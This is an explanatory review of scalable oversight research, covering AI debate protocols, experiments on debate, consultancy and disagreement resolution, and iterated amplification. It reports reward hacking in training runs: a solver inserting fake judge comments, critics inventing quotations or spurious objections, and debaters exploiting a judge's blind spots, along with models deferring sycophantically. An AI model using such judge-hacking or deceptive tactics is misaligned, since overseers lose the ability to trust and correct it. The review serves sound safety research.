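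For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 90 published papers support it, and 60 do. Overturning the claim requires errors in at least 15 of those 60. The most damaging pattern spreads the 15 errors evenly, so each supporting paper is wrong with probability ¼ and the conclusion is certainly wrong. That makes ρ equal to 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, one error is enough, so ρ is 10. The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still earns more than she lost before.

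If stability fails, Alice may lose even when she is honest, but she still can't count on winning by being dishonest. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting arguments. This is reasonable for a training signal, but it could exclude much of mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for such claims.

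The result has other limits. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of about 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is around a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes that Bob adapts to a strategy Alice has settled on. The researchers prove that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that consults the true answers, so nobody could run it to build him, and training would have to find him some other way. They also corrected the main theorem, because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't support the theorem.

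### Choosing what to check at random

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that covers the same stable problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. At the last level, a human checks her answer, and Alice wins if the human agrees.

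Alice claims that 60 of the 90 papers support her conclusion, and Bob draws one of the 60. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of her 60 answers must be false, so he picks a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed support from 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With a limit of 4, she would lose at once. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that combines uncertain human judgements and depends on each one being right.

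With three levels and a limit of 4, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 64 runs on average. About 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it, and each run ends with one human judgement. If Alice used 90 subclaims at every level, an exhaustive check would take 729,000 human judgements.

This guarantee applies to each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these arguments. In an argument with d levels and sensitivity ρ at each, finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgements.

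Bob's honest strategy in this protocol requires no knowledge of the subject. He only needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument, do a calculation and make a random draw, and a program under the judge's control could do all of that. The result would be close to the spot checks of Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues describe the condition in that work as a single-step special case of their own. An opponent with expertise could still go straight to a flaw he has found. But when the flaw is hidden from everyone, a knowledgeable opponent may add little to a well-designed random audit.

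### What if the judge is wrong?

These debate protocols define truth by the human's answers at the last level. Real judges make mistakes, so Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges. This works well if the judges' mistakes are independent. With nine such judges, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Majority voting fails when judges share a mistaken belief. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and identifying questions on which human verdicts are unreliable. The last option may be the most useful against shared errors, because people can then decline to use those verdicts.

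An opponent can make the judge's systematic errors more harmful. Suppose a correct argument rests on 1,000 elementary claims, and the judge is mistaken about ten of them. A random check would land on one of those ten 1% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knows the judge's blind spots can steer the debate to one every time. Having a program choose the claim would prevent this, but it would also stop Bob from pointing the judge to a real flaw he had found. A dishonest Alice could also still rely on claims that the judge wrongly believes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves unsolved.

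Irving suspects that a judge above a certain threshold of reasoning ability and moral judgement can use debate to supervise much stronger models, while below it debate gets nowhere or ends in disaster. He thinks people are probably near the threshold, but calls the idea mostly an educated guess. To measure how much margin there is, he proposes choosing questions with known answers, rewarding debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, and increasing the difference until honest arguments stop winning.

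## What do experiments show when debate is compared with the alternatives?

Irving's threshold is a claim about real judges, so only experiments can test it. The results up to 2024 depended on whether the judge could see the material. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. People and weaker models judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

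The 2024 comparison by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added questions that the judge could see in full, in areas such as mathematics and logic. On these questions, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and often none over a judge working alone. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* describes one set of results in which debate beat the unaided judge for only one of four judge models, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The paper's own tests on mathematics problems gave similar results.

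### Why a consultant who must lie is a weak baseline

The coin flip that assigns the consultant's answer can make a trusting judge look much worse than open consultancy would.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers a consultant defends and 85% of the incorrect ones. If a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the correct answer, the judge is right 55% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as in the 2024 comparison, the same judge is right 82% of the time. Debate with 70% accuracy would look clearly better than consultancy in the first case and clearly worse in the second, although the judge is equally bad at spotting false answers in both.

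The coin flip is therefore a poor guide to what debate adds when models argue for what they believe, so Elasky and colleagues compare debate with open consultancy.

Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of a training signal. If 84 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all of them, the judge is 84% accurate but gives the model no reason to prefer correct answers. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of one score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of those answers the judge labels correctly with how often the judge is right when it labels an answer that way. The judge who accepts everything scores 91% on correct answers and 0% on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 46%.

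A debate also gives the judge two models' work to read, where a single consultant gives only one, so a fairer test adds a comparison with two consultants who advise the judge independently.

### Models that settle their own disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes that test. It also drops the fixed positions that Worley objected to, and draws on methods that mediators use with people. The protocol runs as follows:

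1. Two models answer the same question separately. The researchers keep only questions on which the models disagree and exactly one of them is right.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each model revises its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
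5. The judge reads the question and the whole exchange, and gives an answer.

For example, if two models recommended different transit designs to the city planner, their disagreement might depend on whether a cost estimate includes the tunnels. Once they settled that, one of them could change its recommendation without losing anything.

The researchers used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed on 367 of these, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking disagreed on the other 253. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. In the independent advice setup, each of the two models that disagreed argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's work, and the judge read both arguments. The researchers used only prompting, without training any of the models.

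The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row is the accuracy from always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Independent advice | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

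Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, model pair and judge. In eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

However, exactly one of the two models' answers is correct, so a coin toss between them would be right 50% of the time. Debate scored 49.2%, so the arguments did not help these judges choose between the two answers. Much of the 12.9-point lead comes from debate's poor score. The lead over independent advice is only 5.1 points, and it comes entirely from GLM and Kimi. For GPT-4o and Claude, discussing the question gave worse results than advising the judge separately.

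The judge also rarely had to choose between different answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two models ended up agreeing on 607 of the 619 questions they completed, and the judge adopted their shared answer on 605 of those. A program that copied the agreed answer would have scored almost the same. The researchers see this as a strength because a weak judge can't spoil a good discussion. But it also means the judge can't correct a bad discussion, so the experiment mostly measures how often two models agree on the correct answer.

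Someone who knew which model was stronger could have scored 64.6% by always trusting it, without any discussion. To check whether this explained their result, the researchers removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, with unweighted averages of 58.8% for disagreement resolution and 42.4% for debate. Always trusting one model would score about 50% on these questions, so the discussions did help. They hurt accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was only 34% to 36%.

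More capable judges did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution. The researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude questions and ranked the three judges on each test by how well they did alone. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher with debate. A stronger judge can presumably check some of the disputed claims itself and benefits from seeing both sides defended to the end.

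The researchers also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' stated confidence closely tracks whether they are right. A very weak judge can only guess between two debaters, so it will be right about half the time. Under disagreement resolution, both models end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. Here β is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), taken from whichever model has the larger average.

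That guarantee exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625. In the experiment, models reported high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would therefore have a β of (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, which is not below the threshold. So the proof cannot explain the advantage in the experiment, though the reasoning behind it is plausible.

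### Agreement traps

An agreement trap occurs when both models settle on the wrong answer even though one of them started with the right answer. Since nearly every discussion ended in agreement and the judge accepted the agreed answer, these traps caused almost all of the remaining errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement traps occurred between GPT-4o and Claude on roughly six in ten questions.

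A trap may be worse for the planner than an open dispute. If the models still disagree about whether the estimate omits the tunnels, she at least knows there is something to investigate, but if the model that pointed out the omission wrongly switches to the other's answer, she sees only that the two agree.

The models' stated confidence would have done little to help her spot wrong answers, because they seem to have been usually confident whether they were right or wrong. Their average squared error was about 0.1 when they held the right answer and about 0.5 when they held the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would have similar errors, 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The researchers conclude instead that models are better calibrated when moving towards the truth.

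GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and about two in five of those changes were from right to wrong. This looks more like deference to Claude than careful examination of a crux. Prompting a model to be less sycophantic (less eager to agree) hardly helped. The number of correct results on the 126 GPQA questions stayed between 84 and 86 whether the prompts discouraged or encouraged sycophancy.

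The researchers assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because a liar only has to persuade the other model once, and the judge will then almost certainly go along. In a debate, the other model still has a reason to expose the lie. The results can't settle this because no model in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone.

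The choice of questions also makes the results hard to apply. The researchers used the answer key to exclude cases in which both models were wrong, which nobody could do in real use. Two wrong models can at best reach the right answer by accident, because the protocol only lets each model keep its answer or adopt the other's.

### A judge that reasons dialectically

In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) also let models argue for what they believe, but kept the contest between them and changed how the judge decides. Two expert models defend rival answers, and a third, "blind" model picks the winner using what Ranaldi and Ranaldi call dialectic argumentation. They report that this consistently beat relying on a single expert across six tasks, which included questions in several languages and questions with images. They also trained the experts on a weaker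 judge's verdicts and report that the verdicts were a useful training signal.

Ranaldi and Ranaldi use "dialectic" to mean a judge weighing arguments from two other models, rather than a cycle that a single model goes through, as in Worley's protocol. Their experts disagree from the start, so neither has to invent an opposing case. Their comparison with a single expert also adds both a second expert and a new way of judging. It therefore supports consulting two models that disagree, but provides little evidence about whether one model should argue with itself.

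No published experiment appears to test Worley's protocol. Some researchers have had a single model write an opinion, a counterargument and a synthesis, then had other models score the syntheses for qualities such as clarity and originality. High scores would not show that the answers were more often right. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) trained a model to reason from thesis to antithesis to synthesis, but only to work out who or what caused a failure.

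### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people and models, using ten topics. By design, about half of the participants in each group started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged one debate.

Of the 507 participants, 92 were in the basic debate condition, where accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct) to 57.6% (53 correct). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% (41 correct) to 48.8% (39 correct), even though they became more confident.

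The gain from debate is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below 50%, so even people who guessed again would probably have improved. Guessing would usually produce between 37 and 55 correct answers out of 92, and the debate group's 53 falls within that range.

Two other groups that also read a debate before discussing it provide some support. Accuracy rose after the debate from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the consistent direction makes it more likely that debate helped.

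Combining people's verdicts worked better than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among participants after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged. Confidence alone was also informative, since people who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time.

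Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy in per cent when the researchers had not given them any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

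Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could correct few errors but could overturn many right answers. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemma may have been too weak to follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap.

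To create more room for correction, the researchers also instructed judges to start from a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to adopt the belief and to abandon it if they found strong enough reasons in the debate. A judge that kept its answer may just have been following the instruction to adopt the belief.

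The panels of model judges offer separate evidence about agreement traps. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern: lone correct judges gave way 18.7% of the time, and lone incorrect judges 25.8%. Using different models may make agreement safer. But it isn't enough by itself, because GPT-4o and Claude fell into many traps despite coming from different companies.

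### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether debate will help a model judge. Their judges had full information and decided whether a proposed solution was correct. A proposer wrote the solution and argued for it, and a critic read it and chose whether to agree. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge.

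The table gives the change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution itself, according to the researchers' review of the transcripts.

| Debating model / judge | Task | Change (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
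| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt for the judge halved the first one to 7.3 points. All three came largely from judges recognizing wrong solutions more often. The share of wrong solutions that they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before.

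Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it gives the judge a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved, and neither held for the other two. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

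Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain there. The longer exchange does not explain it either. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so a single critique may be enough when the advice comes from untrained models.

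These results provide less evidence about the effect of opposing rewards, because the critic could agree with the proposer, both could win, and nobody trained either to beat the other. The experiment therefore shows the value of an independent second opinion, which developers could also use in a cooperative protocol.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and say more simply that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Their earlier paper reported that a judge's raw ability did not predict the gains. Five pairings are too few to decide between the two accounts, particularly as the three that improved were also the most capable.

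A threshold in judge ability would fit the experiments on disagreement resolution, where debate was no better than chance for very weak judges but was the better protocol for stronger ones. It would also mean that results from small models could underestimate how well debate works with a competent person as the judge. But knowing that a threshold exists would not show whether that person is above it on a question no one can check.

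Another possible weakness is that the critic and the judge came from the same model family in every pairing. *When does debate help a weak judge* raises the concern that such a critic may miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers planned to test critics from other families.

### Training models to win debates

Through training, debaters can learn what a particular judge will believe, which prompted models have had no chance to do. Earlier attempts to train debaters had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They assigned each debater a side and hid the stories from the judge, who again depended on the debaters for evidence.

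Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the mathematics experiment with a solver and a critic to study the harder case in which the judge sees the whole problem. They asked whether the critic could reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

When the judge's verdicts were the only reward, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. When the reward came from a program that checked the final answers, accuracy reached 77.3%, an approximate upper limit. The critic therefore closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the program.

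The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. However, the researchers trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of its training examples were solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, and the main comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the critic.

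The transcripts make it more plausible that the critic itself made a difference. Without a critic, the solver began inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

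Training did not make the critic honest. Its prompt described it as an "honest broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Many of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. A prompt that instead asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

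The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, because correct solutions were the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

In another run, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic kept the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations, but they drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

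Elasky and colleagues, who did not train the models in their experiments, found that rebuttals added nothing. One explanation is that rebuttals become useful only once the critic has learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals with their normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

Debate requires a model to convince the judge of the right answer, which may be harder than recognising it. In a further test, the researchers used an answer key to train critics in two ways. One critic earned rewards for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. The other earned rewards for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

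Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less favourable outcome. They trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems that it could already mostly solve, again with a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave it room to improve on these problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections that the judge accepted.

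Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to their harder problems and more capable models. But their own runs without a word limit failed in much the same way, and they think models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Both studies suggest that debate can improve a solver, but the judge's reliability depends on details such as the length of a critique, which developers would struggle to adjust without known answers to measure against.

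Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, replaced training with a method that takes less compute. They had models produce several attempts and selected the one that did best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker open-weight models, and the tasks covered programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics. Selection made the proposer's answers more accurate. Where it also led to exploitation of the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced that exploitation.

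Selecting the best attempts of both the proposer and the critic gave no measurable benefit over selecting only the proposer's and leaving the critic unchanged. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, training against a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. These findings could both be right because the methods differ. Long training can teach a proposer new tricks that a fixed critic could not adapt to, whereas choosing among a few attempts cannot.

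Protocols with stronger theoretical guarantees have similar problems in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover and estimator roles on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

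## What does iterated amplification require of the human overseer?

A debate judge only has to make a decision after the models have argued. The overseer in iterated amplification also has to choose the questions and combine the answers, and no opponent has an incentive to point out her mistakes. The result therefore depends heavily on how well she does this work.

### The procedure

In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a post that criticises the scheme, H is the human and A₀ is a simple first model. Every round follows the same rule:

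Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Amplify(H, Aₙ) is the person working with copies of the current model, and Distil is the training step that follows. Christiano and colleagues ran the procedure as four processes at the same time:

1. The system draws a question Q. The human H asks a subquestion, the current model X answers it, and H asks the next one, up to a fixed number. H then answers Q, and the system stores the whole record.
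2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answers H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place on many more questions, with X still answering the subquestions.
4. X learns from the resulting pairs of questions and final answers to answer in one step.

H′ saves the overseer's time. It only has to learn how to ask sub-questions and combine the answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. But X then learns mostly from an imitation of the overseer. X's replies also change as it improves, so she has to keep supplying new records of how she works with it. Otherwise H′ will imitate how she worked with an earlier version of X.

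X begins by answering at random. The person can answer the simplest questions without help, so X learns to copy those answers first. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns those answers too. The range of questions X can answer gradually grows.

Christiano calls the ideal version of this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. If everyone asks three subquestions, the tree contains 121 people with four levels below the person at the top, and 88,573 with ten. Nobody has to run this tree, because the assistants have already learned to give the answers of a smaller tree, and each successful round of training adds roughly one level. IDA can therefore fail because HCH itself gives bad answers, or because the trained model doesn't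 match HCH.

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), explains that Christiano aims for an agent that tries to do what its overseer wants and is about as capable as some known machine learning method that offers no such assurance. Even if the approach fully succeeds, Christiano does not promise that the agent will solve every problem a person can or that it will never cause a catastrophe.

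### One question from start to finish

Suppose the city planner must choose between her two transit designs, the first of which needs tunnels. She has four tasks, and she can get any of them wrong.

| What she does | In the transit example | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses subquestions | She asks how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong | She never asks about disruption during construction, so no model estimates it |
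| Judges the answers | She asks which earlier projects the cost estimate relies on, and learns that none had tunnels | She accepts the estimate because it looks detailed |
| Combines them | She decides how much extra risk a lower price can justify | She counts the money and forgets the passengers who would lose their bus |
| Notices when an answer is unsafe to rely on | Two copies give very different tunnel costs, so she marks the point as unresolved | She uses the figure that suits the design she prefers |

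X has no outside standard for identifying which of the overseer's decisions were mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how she coordinates the copies of X. X learns her view of acceptable risk and her habit of forgetting about bus passengers from the same examples. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated X to help choose subquestions and combine answers too, and by then it will have learned what makes a good subquestion from the ones she chose earlier.

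The fourth task is the easiest to overlook. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program played the human and returned a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, to find the distance between two points in a network, it asked X for the first stop on the route and returned a question mark if that stop wasn't next to the starting point. The planner has no such quick test for most of what her assistants tell her.

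### Can people break hard questions into easy steps?

Christiano and colleagues rest the scheme on one key assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. They argue that this assumption is weaker than it seems. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be split into parts that can be done in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though employees have careers and rivalries to manage, which the copies don't.

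Their experiments tested whether the training works when someone already knows how to break the task down. In one of five tasks, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. The program split a question about 20 applications into two: where the item ends up after ten, and where ten more lead from there. It could look up a single application directly.

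The models learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with models that trained on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without correct answers to train on. The program supplied every decomposition, so the experiments did not test whether people can decompose real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

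Real tasks also need a wider range of training questions, because X can only help with tunnel costs if it was trained on questions of that kind. The designer therefore has to anticipate the subquestions overseers will ask, and the subquestions of those, as well as the questions people care about for their own sake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the key assumption. He set out his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined agents that each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how a series of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about curvature without calculating all of it. He could not think of an everyday comparison that would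 explain the method to someone who didn't know calculus. He suspected that the agents could succeed only by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood.

Christiano answered that he would rather run experiments on simpler tasks where the two of them expected different results. He also thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, but he offered no evidence for this prediction in the exchange. A current language model that can explain Hessian-free optimisation doesn't settle the matter either, because it learned about the method from text rather than assembling it from one-day contributions.

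Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's scheme, gave a more ordinary example. Someone who has learned French by exposure can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If each helper sees only a few words, nobody applies that skill to the whole sentence. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts this and says that after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the system learns to use outside resources well, including human translators.

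Planning has skills like this too. An experienced engineer may look at a station drawing and see at once that the platform will be overcrowded. The planner could ask her, but then the system relies on an expert whose reasoning it can't break down or check. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed obstacles that he thought might defeat his approach altogether. One was that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human and also impossible to decompose safely.

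### How small errors add up

Breaking a question down also creates more chances for error. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and the overseer and her assistants get each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, they would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

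If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises to 97%.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and so do people who learned from the same manual. The table still assumes that each answer is right 99% of the time, but varies the share of errors that affect all three answers at once.

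| Share of each answer's errors that all three have in common | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One in ten | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

Before trusting a majority vote, the planner would have to know why her assistants err as well as how often.

The assumption that all hundred steps must be right is harsh. Her choice between two designs may still be right if a forecast of delays is wrong, though perhaps not if a tunnel is missing. The toy experiments also show that training can overcome some of the accumulated error. When the task was to apply a rule repeatedly, the team of human stand-in and model was slightly less accurate at one level of difficulty than the model alone was at the level below, because each harder answer depended on several easier ones. But the model became reliable at the easier level first, so the team had more reliable answers to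 build on at the next. The researchers could see this because they knew the right answers.

The 99% figure also treats the overseer's error rate as fixed. Zhang and colleagues, whose user checks a model's claims for herself, point out that the model's answers can influence which questions come next. Their guarantee therefore requires a limit on the user's error rate that holds after any possible conversation, not just on average over typical ones. An assistant that leads the planner towards the subjects she knows least about could make her err much more often than she did when her error rate was measured.

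### Can the overseer stay ahead of the model?

If X only imitates the amplified overseer, it is unlikely to surpass it. In the toy experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the team's judgements as rewards and train X to maximise them. A model trained this way can discover answers that the team rates highly but would not have thought of, including bad ones. The planner then faces the same problem that the programming students had with RLHF, except that she has assistants to help her.

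For this to work, the team has to know everything the model knows that is relevant to the model's answer. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano calls the property he wants "ascription universality", meaning roughly that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If the model knows that the first design will flood, a team with this property would know it too. Nobody has shown that a team of people and models can have this property.

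Yudkowsky illustrates what an overseer might miss with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. She can easily check that it solves cubes, but she would find it much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training that rewards only what the overseer can check gives no protection against additional behaviour that she can't see.

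He conceded that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this, because the imitation would have the person's properties and no others. But imitating something exactly is often harder than outperforming it. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He concluded that a model able to imitate people faithfully would already be dangerously powerful, and that a less faithful one might lose the qualities that made those people trustworthy.

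Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He planned to let a more capable overseer see the weaker model's internal workings, so that she could understand why it acted as it did, and to search separately for situations in which it would behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. In Hubinger's version, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the amplified overseer also inspects the model whenever its training target changes.

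Language models have since become good at imitating human writing without being superhuman at everything, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that convincing imitation requires extreme intelligence. His worry about unfaithful imitation still applies, because a model can write like the planner on ordinary days and behave unlike her in a situation its training data did not cover.

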